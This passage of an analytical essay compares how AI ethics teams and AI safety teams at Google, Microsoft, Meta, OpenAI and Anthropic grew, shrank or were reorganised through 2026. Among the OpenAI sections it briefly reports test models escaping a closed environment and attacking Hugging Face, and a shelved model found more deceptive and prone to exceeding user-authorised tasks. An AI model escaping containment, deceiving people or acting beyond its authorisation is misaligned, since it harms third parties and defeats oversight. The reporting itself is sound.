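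Commenters thought the 2025 total was too low. One pointed out that the author kept revising past figures upwards, with the 2016 count of technical researchers rising from fewer than 50 in the first version to more than 100 in the second. If the pattern continued, the true figure for 2025 would be 50 to 100 percent higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people. But the assumption of constant staff would have raised the early figures anyway, which weakens the argument. A better reason to suspect undercounting is that the author included only full-time safety teams. Another commenter was surprised at how few people the list gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the author conceded that many others at such companies might work on safety some of the time. The list also contained at least one overcount, since one organisation appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

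### Growth in numbers and growth in share

A group can grow and still become a smaller part of its field. Suppose a field has 100 safety researchers and 10,000 other staff. If the number of safety researchers grows by 21 percent a year and the number of other staff by 35 percent, after three years there will be 177 safety researchers and about 24,600 others. The field will then have one safety researcher for every 139 other staff, compared with one for every 100 at the start, so the safety researchers' share will have fallen by about 28 percent.

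The 35 percent is the midpoint of a rough range of 30 to 40 percent that a commenter on the field estimate proposed. The commenter noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers doubled roughly every two years. This evidence is weak because a company's new employees include salespeople and lawyers, and one researcher can write many papers.

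The direction of the result does not depend much on the exact rate, however:

| Yearly growth of the rest of the field | Fall in safety's share over three years, at 21 percent a year | Fall if safety staff doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 19 percent | 9 percent |
| 35 percent | 28 percent | 19 percent |
| 40 percent | 35 percent | 27 percent |

Safety staff would have had to grow as fast as everyone else to keep their share, and neither estimate of their growth reaches 30 percent a year. Undercounting would change this only if it got worse over time. If the author missed half of the safety staff in both 2022 and 2025, the growth rate would stay the same.

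Google DeepMind's safety teams are a partial exception. They grew 39 percent in a year, near the top of the commenter's range, and were growing even faster in 2024. They probably held or increased their share of the field, but without yearly staff figures for Google DeepMind, outsiders can't tell whether they also held or increased their share of the company's staff.

### The size of the ethics side

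Google's responsible AI group had about 100 researchers in 2021, and Google never showed that it had reached the 200 it promised. Even at its 2021 size, the group was several times as large as Google DeepMind's safety teams at the start of 2023. The count also excluded people elsewhere in Google who did related work. Tulsee Doshi, the group's head of product, told Tech Brew in 2022 that these included product, legal and policy teams, and researchers who studied fairness in image recognition. Google had also moved its accessibility team out of the ethics organisation. Such moves could raise or lower a later total without Google hiring or dismissing anyone.

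Microsoft published better figures. *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), published two months after the company closed Ethics & Society, said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of another job. Microsoft argued that a single team could never have done the work. It said it had modelled its arrangements on those for privacy and security, with senior leaders and trained "champions" in each main business group.

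Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says the company's responsible AI staff grew 16.6 percent in the second half of 2023, to more than 400 people. More than half worked on it full time, up from 129 people about a year earlier to over 200. The overall increase of about 58 people was nearly twice the size of Ethics & Society at its peak. But Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) notes that the additional members included existing employees. Microsoft can enlarge such a group by changing job descriptions, so the total is less informative than a count of new hires would be.

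A critical reading came from an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks. Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) guessed that the 400 people amounted to about 300 full-time posts. It compared this with an outside count of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023 and concluded that at most 4 percent of the company's AI workforce was on responsible AI. (This cannot be set directly against the 7 percent at OpenAI, which is a share of all employees.)

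The Center for AI Policy also objected to some of the 400 staff's projects, including an Excel add-in to help users check AI-written code and a study of when programmers find code suggestions useful, which it thought were closer to market research than to safety. The objection is fair for those projects, and it also applies to the figures from before the increase. But Microsoft's staff were also testing generative AI products for stereotyping and other harmful content, which is ordinary work for an ethics team.

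The Center for AI Policy found that words such as "catastrophe", "weapon" and "nuclear" did not appear in Microsoft's 2024 report. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes tracking the risk of losing control of its models, and working with eight outside firms and government institutes on dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. A new count of Microsoft's responsible AI staff would therefore mix ethics and safety work, much as OpenAI's figure of 200 does.

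Microsoft has stopped giving a total headcount in the staffing sections of its responsible AI reports. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and the 2026 report both describe the executives, division leads and champions without saying how many people there are. The workload has certainly risen. Of the roughly 1,900 sensitive uses of AI that Microsoft has reviewed since 2019, more than 450 came in the year to June 2026, and it also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in that year. But a heavy workload is poor evidence of a growing staff, because reviews at Google more than doubled shortly before the company split up the team responsible for them.

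### Larger, or better known?

| Group | Date | People | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, responsible AI research | May 2021 | About 100, with 200 promised | Google |
| Microsoft, responsible AI | May 2023 | Nearly 350, of whom 129 full time | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, responsible AI | December 2023 | Over 400, more than half full time | Microsoft |
| Google DeepMind, catastrophic-risk safety | August 2024 | 30 to 50 | One of its researchers |
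| Technical AI safety, all organisations | 2025 | About 600 | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI, all safety groups | May 2026 | About 200 | Court testimony |

Outsiders can check only the field estimate, because its author published the list, and a reader found an organisation that appeared on it twice. Kolter gave OpenAI's figure in court, which is a reason to trust it more than a press release, but outsiders cannot see whom it includes. They also cannot see whom the numbers from Google and Microsoft include, and both companies were being criticised for their treatment of ethics staff when they published those numbers.

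Taken at face value, the figures don't show that any safety team was larger than the ethics operations at Google or Microsoft before 2024. Microsoft had 129 full-time ethics staff in 2023, more than twice as many people as Google DeepMind's safety teams had in 2024. Microsoft's ethics staff was also growing when the company closed its best-known ethics team. The claim that safety teams grew as ethics teams shrank fits Twitter's dismissals much better than it fits Microsoft's changes.

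The safety teams were certainly easier to notice. OpenAI introduced Superalignment with two well-known scientists in charge, a four-year deadline and a large compute commitment. It launched Preparedness with a public contest. At the time, a colleague's hiring post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, named only Madry and two early members. Microsoft, by contrast, mentioned its 129 full-time responsible AI staff in parentheses in the blog post explaining why it had closed Ethics & Society.

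## What happened to the safety teams from 2024 on?

OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years in July 2023 and dissolved it ten months later. It then broke up two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment by February 2026, and in July 2026 it merged its safety and research organisations. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company also disbanded its Preparedness team. Safety researchers resigned from other companies too, but nearly all the known break-ups of safety teams happened at OpenAI, so the break-ups are better evidence about OpenAI than about the industry.

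### The board crisis

The safety teams' trouble started with OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the company in 2023. Some of its members were chiefly concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. In November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Ilya Sutskever, a director who led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, voted to fire Altman, and the board chose him to break the news.

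The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, not that he had neglected safety. But the safety of OpenAI's systems was a point of contention for some directors and staff, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Altman had also clashed with one director, Helen Toner, over an AI safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

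OpenAI's staff rebelled against Altman's dismissal, and Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in it. Altman got his job back, and Sutskever and several other directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, saw this as the turning point. In an interview for Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), he said that three directors focused on AGI safety had lost their board seats, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" ever since. He admitted that he didn't know what went on behind the scenes. Still, the directors had been able to overrule the chief executive, which no research team could do. After they left, the safety staff depended on managers whose plans the staff might want to slow down.

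It also left Superalignment without one of its two leaders. Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee until May 2024 but never went back to work. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the fullest account of the team's last months, cites people familiar with the team who denied some press reports that he was running it remotely. They said he had no access to its work after late November. If so, Leike led the team alone for more than half of its existence.

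### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. But Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed for its research. He ended by telling his colleagues that they could still change the company's culture and that he was counting on them.

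OpenAI told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The company said that it had begun moving the team's work into its other research groups "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). If that is right, the reorganisation was under way before Leike resigned, so the departure of the team's leaders may not explain why it was disbanded. The reorganisation may also have been one of the things Leike was objecting to.

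Altman first responded that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. He and Brockman then signed a longer reply, which said OpenAI was willing to delay a release over safety concerns and would concentrate on testing the models it was developing. Kahn took this to mean much less emphasis on theoretical work to make future, more powerful models safe.

The disagreement was about science as well as resources. Superalignment was founded on the argument that today's methods will fail on much smarter systems. People who accept that argument will not think better testing of current models can replace the team's research, but those who doubt it could reasonably prefer experiments on existing models.

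That month the company formed a safety and security committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across all its projects. In August the company appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to its board, and he now chairs the committee.

### The computing power

OpenAI reviews its research teams' computing budgets every quarter. Between reviews, teams can ask for extra computing power, which staff call "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's regular quarterly allocation was far below 20 percent, and that senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

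Nobody had told the team what the promise meant, so it is unclear whether this broke it. If OpenAI owed Superalignment 20 percent every year, it clearly broke its promise. If it owed 5 percent a year, only about 4 percent was due when the team closed after ten months. One source mentioned a third possibility, 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth, in which case less than 2 percent was due. The sources did not give a figure for the compute the team received, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met either of these lower amounts.

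The rejected requests are better evidence than the percentage of whether OpenAI meant to keep its promise. If it did, on whatever schedule, it had little reason to keep refusing a team so far below its promised share. OpenAI may well have had too few chips for everybody, but a guaranteed share is only useful when chips are short.

Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board crisis, and another said the team had been short from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, and if the second one is, the shortage was not simply a punishment for Sutskever's vote. The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for its allocation. All of them spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

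In December 2023, the Superalignment team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale imitation of people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But one source said a lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### How many people left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, down from about 30, a loss of about 14, or 47 percent. Goldman names ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and the researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo had also left, which brings the known departures to 11 and makes his estimate believable.

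The starting figure is less certain. Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, so the figure allows for very few long-term safety researchers elsewhere in the company. Kokotajlo may have been using a narrow definition of such researchers, and he had already left when he made his estimate. With a broader definition, the same departures would be a smaller share of the total. In its reply, as Goldman quoted it, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and gave no count of its own.

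Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, and did not describe an organised walkout. He suspected that many of them shared his view that the company was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow, though he said he could not speak for all of them. He also acknowledged that some former members of Superalignment were doing similar work in other teams, and that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models.

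He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. Goldman does not report a specific paper that OpenAI blocked, so his complaint is harder to test than Timnit Gebru's complaint about Google, which concerned a single paper that anyone can now read. Still, the two complaints suggest that control over publication caused friction for both kinds of team.

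### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led AGI Readiness, the team that advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading AI developer, nor the world was ready. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and that being ready now was different from being on course to be ready in time. However, Fortune counted him among the people at OpenAI who had run into problems over research they wanted to publish.

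OpenAI disbanded the team as Brundage left. According to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, the team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, went to work for the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and OpenAI divided the rest among other teams, which Brundage did not name.

A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage resigned soon afterwards, having been at the company for almost three and a half years. The researcher had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on how to govern AI agents, and was grateful to OpenAI for supporting such neglected subjects. But with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, the researcher expected to do more good from outside. Counts of transferred staff miss losses like this one, because someone who moves to another team in October and resigns a few weeks later appears in the news as a transfer.

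Brundage's exit also came a month after Murati, McGrew and Barret Zoph, a research vice president, announced theirs. Kahn's sources had connected Murati and McGrew with the refused requests for compute. OpenAI was therefore losing senior people on both sides of that dispute, so it is risky to treat any single departure in 2024 as a judgement on safety.

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team, led by Joshua Achiam, on 25 September 2024, the same day Murati said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that by February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team, moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July 2026.

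According to Platformer, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Gizmodo described the team as the apparent successor to Superalignment, but Superalignment was trying to solve a technical problem and had more than three times as many people. Judged by its main work, Mission Alignment was at most a borderline safety team, and OpenAI probably lost much less research when it closed than when Superalignment did.

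### Three heads of Preparedness

Preparedness, the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, outlived Superalignment by at least two years, but its leader kept changing. In July 2024, nine months after announcing the team, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who had set it up, to another role in its research organisation. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that the company told staff about the change the week before the news came out.

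A later head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in spring 2025 to become an intern on a team that develops healthcare applications of AI. Candela had spent years in management, had not written code for any product in more than a decade, and wanted to get back to building things. A spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had also recently put all safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years.

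The team's third head, Dylan Scandinaro, held the post for about six months from February 2026. According to a summary of the Financial Times' reporting on the website of Fame Systems, an IT company, Scandinaro then moved to work on the safety of recursively self-improving AI, meaning systems that help to develop their own successors. The team had lost its leader again, although the new role still dealt with catastrophic risk and its narrower subject may have suited a specialist.

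OpenAI reassigned Madry, Candela asked for a change, and Scandinaro moved to a related problem. But frequent changes of leader are bad for a team whose job includes telling a company that a model is too dangerous to release. A new head needs time to learn the tests and earn the trust of the people who build the models, and Madry and Scandinaro each led the team for less than a year.

### The merger with research

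In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

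Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. The job covered alignment work on the company's models and the Preparedness tests. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, took over as interim head.

Chen explained the change by saying that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them at shorter intervals, which gave safety staff more work and made it harder for them to coordinate. This is a sensible reason to reorganise, but it is also an admission that the company's decision to move faster caused some of the safety staff's problems.

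Combining the two jobs could raise or lower the safety staff's standing. A leader responsible for both research and safety has to trade one against the other, and the safety staff no longer have a separate chief to argue their side at that level. But OpenAI gave the combined job to someone from the safety side, Glaese, who was already its head of alignment. In 2023, by contrast, Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into the organisation that built its generative AI products.

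Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but found no direct evidence that the company had used Heidecke's departure to cut safety procedures and ship products faster. Gizmodo also listed the departure of Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. That research concerns a present harm, and many companies would have given the work to an ethics team.

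Agarwal also left in July. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left after less than a year in the job. OpenAI lost its heads of ethics and safety within about a month.

Several commercial executives left OpenAI at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave and stayed on as an adviser. Brockman was rebuilding the leadership before an expected stock-market listing and hoped to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. One anonymous source called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, which may be unfair to some of them. Because the heads of revenue, ethics and safety all left in the same summer, the exits alone do not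 show that the company was singling out safety.

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The newspaper said the company had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, as part of streamlining before the listing. Altman had been telling employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

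An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the company had not disbanded its Preparedness team and had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). They all reported to Saachi Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Engadget, which had repeated the original story, apologised for the inaccuracy and wrote that, as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed Preparedness.

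Constantin (2026) handled the denial differently in *OpenAI preparedness team*. She added OpenAI's statement to the top of her article, admitted that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing, and left the original text unchanged. She also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines did. In both, separate people lead the work on separate dangers, and nobody has the title of head of Preparedness. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff are still a team. If they work together under Jain, OpenAI is right and Preparedness has lost a layer of management. If the company has embedded them in groups with other work to do, the Financial Times' word "disbanded" is reasonable.

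The distinction matters more for Preparedness than for most teams because OpenAI founded it to apply a single policy to very different dangers, so that somebody would judge a model's overall risk before release. Constantin objected that no single team now had a full view of the risks. By OpenAI's account, Jain has that view, but is also responsible for running the rest of the company's safety work.

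Persuasion was the part of Preparedness's original work in 2023 that overlapped most with an ethics team's, but OpenAI's statement does not mention a leader for it.

The timing attracted as much attention as the change itself. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios, citing Wired, reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when this came to light. If OpenAI did break up the team responsible for catastrophic risk a few weeks later, the decision looks reckless.

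But an accident like this can be a good reason to move safety specialists closer to the people who train the models. Brockman said that the company's advances called for stronger safeguards and closer links between research, safety and security, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reported that OpenAI also froze or slowed some of its research after the attack and strengthened its monitoring. Slowing research is costly for a company preparing to sell shares, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. People inside the company seem to have been uneasy. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that OpenAI was not focused enough.

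Fame Systems called Preparedness the third specialised safety team that OpenAI had dissolved. It would be the fourth if AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment both count. If OpenAI's account is correct, the total is still three.

### October 2026

Two more stories about OpenAI became public in October. The company fired three researchers over confidentiality. Separately, David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

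Only Robinson's departure was a protest. It resembles Leike's, except that Robinson's job was to describe the safety of OpenAI's models to the public. The dismissals are more like Google's treatment of Margaret Mitchell in 2021, when the company also gave the handling of confidential material as a reason. Such a dismissal may have nothing to do with the subject of a person's research, so it would be wrong to count the three researchers among the people who left OpenAI over safety.

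### Other companies

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Axios noted that Google and Meta had also scattered the staff of their safety and responsibility teams. All three companies argued that the work belongs throughout a company. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the surest way to get resources and a say in decisions. Superalignment is an awkward example for these critics. It had a published budget, and one of its leaders sat on the board for its first few months, but one source said it was short of compute even then.

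Google DeepMind's catastrophic-risk team, by contrast, grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, and its leaders were still publishing summaries of its research in July 2026.

Anthropic lost individual researchers but is not known to have dissolved a safety team. According to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon resigned, and Coxon, who left in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. This was a broader charge than Leike's, which was that OpenAI was failing to support its safety researchers. Anthropic also gained at least one prominent researcher from OpenAI, Schulman, who joined in August 2024.

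### Transfers and a shelved model

| OpenAI team | Announced | Ended | Size at the end | What happened to the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | About 25, without its two leaders | Reassigned |
| AGI Readiness | No date | October 2024 | No figure | Divided among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | By February 2026 | Seven | Transferred |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | July 2026 in the Financial Times' account; OpenAI says it still exists | No figure | Remained at the company |

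OpenAI is not known to have laid off the members of any of these teams when it reorganised them. At least 32 people moved to other work in the company, about 25 from Superalignment and seven from Mission Alignment. This was much gentler than Twitter's dismissal of its ethics team, but Google, Meta and Microsoft had also transferred most members of the ethics teams they broke up.

Safety leaders at OpenAI seem to have had more control over how they left than ethics leaders at Google did. Leike and Brundage resigned and were free to say why in public, while Google ended Gebru's employment and fired Mitchell. Many of Leike and Brundage's colleagues, however, left without any public explanation.

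OpenAI also kept a large safety staff. Kolter put it at about 200 people in May 2026, two years after Superalignment ended, but that count is too broad to show whether the company had replaced the long-term researchers it lost in 2024.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Reuters, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

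It is hard to find a case in which an ethics team held back one of its company's main products. The picture-cropping software that Twitter withdrew was a minor feature, and Microsoft released Bing Image Creator without its team's main safeguards, according to employees. OpenAI's safety staff had lost their separate chief and possibly one of their teams by September 2026, yet the company stopped a major release because of the result of an alignment test. Outsiders do not know how much of that decision Jain's staff made. The company's executives had just had to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and another accident before the stock-market listing would have been very expensive.

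## Were these ordinary layoffs and reorganisations?

These were partly ordinary layoffs and reorganisations. Three of the seven ethics teams lost people in company-wide layoffs, and most of the other changes to both kinds of team were reorganisations, which are routine at technology companies. But company-wide layoffs explain why a company had to cut staff, not why it chose a particular team. At Microsoft, most of the ethics team had gone before the layoffs began.

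### Shrinking companies and growing ones

The companies that cut ethics teams were often shrinking, while those that built safety teams were mostly growing. Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs, about 5 percent of its staff. According to *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), Meta cut 13 percent of its workforce in 2022 and announced another 10,000 job losses the following March. Twitter dismissed about half of its employees and Twitch about 15 percent. OpenAI grew roughly tenfold between 2021 and 2025, and Anthropic grew from about a dozen people at its founding to more than 2,000 by the end of 2025. Whatever executives think about bias or human extinction, most teams grow in a company that is expanding that fast, and many shrink in one that is cutting jobs.

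Companies also tend to cut whole projects. Meta's plan of March 2023 included cancelling low-priority projects and closing 5,000 vacancies. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video-generation app, in 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by that August. The product chief, the head of Sora and a chief technology officer for business customers had all left on one day in April. At a company with this much turnover, a safety team losing its leader is not remarkable.

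### The odds at Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics & Society team is the easiest case to test because Platformer reported its size at each stage. Microsoft laid off about 5 percent of its employees. If it had chosen them independently, the chance of all seven remaining team members being laid off would have been 0.05 to the seventh power, or about 8 in 10 billion. Microsoft must therefore have cut the team as a unit.

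That tiny probability rules out only the possibility that Microsoft chose people one by one. It doesn't prove that Microsoft was targeting ethics, because a company that closes whole teams will sometimes close an ethics team by chance. Platformer reported that Microsoft still had three other groups working on the risks of AI after the closure, so it had started with four. If Microsoft closed 5 percent of its teams, each group had a 95 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that all four survived was 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81 percent. The chance of losing at least one was therefore about 19 percent.

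Companies close some teams and trim others. If only half of Microsoft's job cuts came from closing whole teams, the chance that any given team was closed falls to 2.5 percent, and the chance of losing at least one of the four groups falls to about 10 percent, which is still not extraordinary.

The loss of one team is only weak evidence that Microsoft was hostile to ethics work. If a hostile Microsoft would have closed each of the four groups with a probability of 25 percent, it would have had a 42 percent chance of closing exactly one. In an ordinary round of layoffs, at the 5 percent rate, that chance would have been 17 percent. A reader who had thought hostility and chance equally likely would now put hostility at about 71 percent. If Microsoft had wanted to get rid of ethics work altogether, and had closed each group with a probability of 75 percent, the chance of losing only one would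 have been about 5 percent, so the survival of the other three is evidence against a purge.

The loss of ethics teams at several companies is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because these companies were in the news for cutting ethics staff. A team at Twitter had about an even chance of being cut, and a team at Twitch had a 15 percent chance. Multiplied by Microsoft's 19 percent, that gives a probability of about 1 in 70 that all three companies would lose an ethics team (assuming that Twitch closed its whole team, which is disputed). But many other technology companies laid people off in the same two years. If 20 of them had each had four such groups and closed teams at Microsoft's rate, about four would have lost at least one by chance.

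Direct evidence of a company's reasons is more useful than any of these figures. According to Bove, Twitter's team knew before the takeover that Elon Musk planned to eliminate it. John Montgomery attributed Microsoft's transfers to the pressure to ship OpenAI's models. Microsoft's layoffs came five months after those transfers, so they explain the end of the team but not the transfers.

The transfers also made the final cut easier. Meyer pointed out that arguably redundant jobs are an obvious target in layoffs. By March 2023 Microsoft had moved most of the team elsewhere and was saying that its product groups had their own people to apply its AI principles. A central team of seven could then easily look redundant.

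### Cuts outside the layoff rounds

Google's break with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell followed a dispute and had nothing to do with saving money. Soon afterwards, Google promised to enlarge their group. The dispute also led to their manager's departure. According to Fortune (2021), Gebru and Mitchell had reported to Samy Bengio and considered him an ally. Bengio lost part of his job when Google put the remaining members under Marian Croak in February 2021, and he resigned in April.

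Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, two months before it laid off 13 percent of its staff. Its revenue was already falling, so closing the team may have been an early cost-cutting measure. Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, and Google transferred its product reviewers in January 2024. Both were reorganisations with no reported dismissals. OpenAI did not break up any of its safety teams as part of a layoff round.

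"Reorganisation" describes many more of the cases than "layoffs" does, but it explains much less, because breaking up a team is a reorganisation by definition, whether the motive is efficiency, impatience or dislike. To show that these break-ups were ordinary, we would need to know how often the same companies break up other teams, such as those working on payments or maps. No such figure is publicly available.

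If, as a rough guess, a company broke up one in five of its teams every year, a new team would have about an even chance of lasting three years. Meta's Responsible Innovation team lasted about four years and Google's more than five, so neither ended unusually early. Twitter's ethics team lasted less than two years. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and its Mission Alignment team about 16. These lifespans leave out teams that still exist, such as Anthropic's, so they make teams look more fragile than they are. Even so, the ethics teams that Google and Meta founded in 2018 lasted several times as long as OpenAI's best-known safety team.

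### Two kinds of company

Most of the ethics teams belonged to large, established companies, and most of the safety teams belonged to AI developers. This makes it hard to tell whether what happened to a team depended on its subject or its employer.

The way out is to look for the less common combinations, which are safety teams at established companies and present-harm teams at AI developers.

| | Present-harm teams | Catastrophic-risk teams |
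|---|---|---|
| Established companies | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and Twitch cut, split or moved theirs | Google DeepMind's grew and remained a team |
| AI developers | Anthropic's survived and joined a larger institute; OpenAI lost its head of ethics | Anthropic kept its teams; OpenAI broke up at least three |

A team's subject alone does not explain how it fared, since Anthropic's present-harm team did not do badly and OpenAI's safety teams did not do well. The type of company alone does not explain it either, since Google DeepMind's safety team did not have the same troubles as Google's ethics teams. But each of these exceptions comes from a single company, and Google DeepMind is hard to classify because it is an AI developer inside an established company.

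### Both kinds of team at Google

Google DeepMind's catastrophic-risk teams grew quickly in 2023. Google cut responsible AI jobs that same year, according to a report that it disputed. The two groups seem to have fared differently under the same parent company, although nobody outside Google knows by how much.

Google gathered its ethics researchers into one organisation in 2021 and transferred most of the ethics staff who reviewed products to trust and safety in January 2024. The reviewers had worked in the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which, according to BTW Media, was already part of the global affairs division, as was trust and safety. Most of them therefore changed departments but stayed in the same division.

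In April 2024 Google moved another group, the responsible AI teams in Google Research, to Google DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the move was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also announced that Google would put all its model-building into DeepMind and merge the groups behind Android, Chrome and its own devices, partly to speed up decisions. This looks like an ordinary reorganisation, because Google was moving the people who checked the models along with the people who built them.

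In early September 2026, Google planned to move an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, nearer to the company's lobbyists, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot dangers in new models. The reason Pichai gave for his 2024 plan cannot explain this move, because it takes the team further from the people who build the models. It is unclear how many of the 90 had come to DeepMind under that plan.

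Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the responsibility team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and also studies how chatbots affect people psychologically. So working on catastrophic risk did not guarantee a team a place in DeepMind.

The move was also part of a larger upheaval. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had become the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California. They also thought the laboratory was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a small step in a long trend.

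Google's existential-risk researchers still had the steadier position. Their AGI Safety and Alignment Team had its own name and leaders in July 2026, and Google is not known to have moved it with the responsibility team. But the comparison is not perfectly fair, because the safety researchers worked at DeepMind, which had its own chief executive, and one of its founders, Shane Legg, sponsored them. The ethics staff worked in Google Research or global affairs for most of the period. An ethics team sponsored by a DeepMind founder might have been just as secure.

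### Present-harm teams at AI developers

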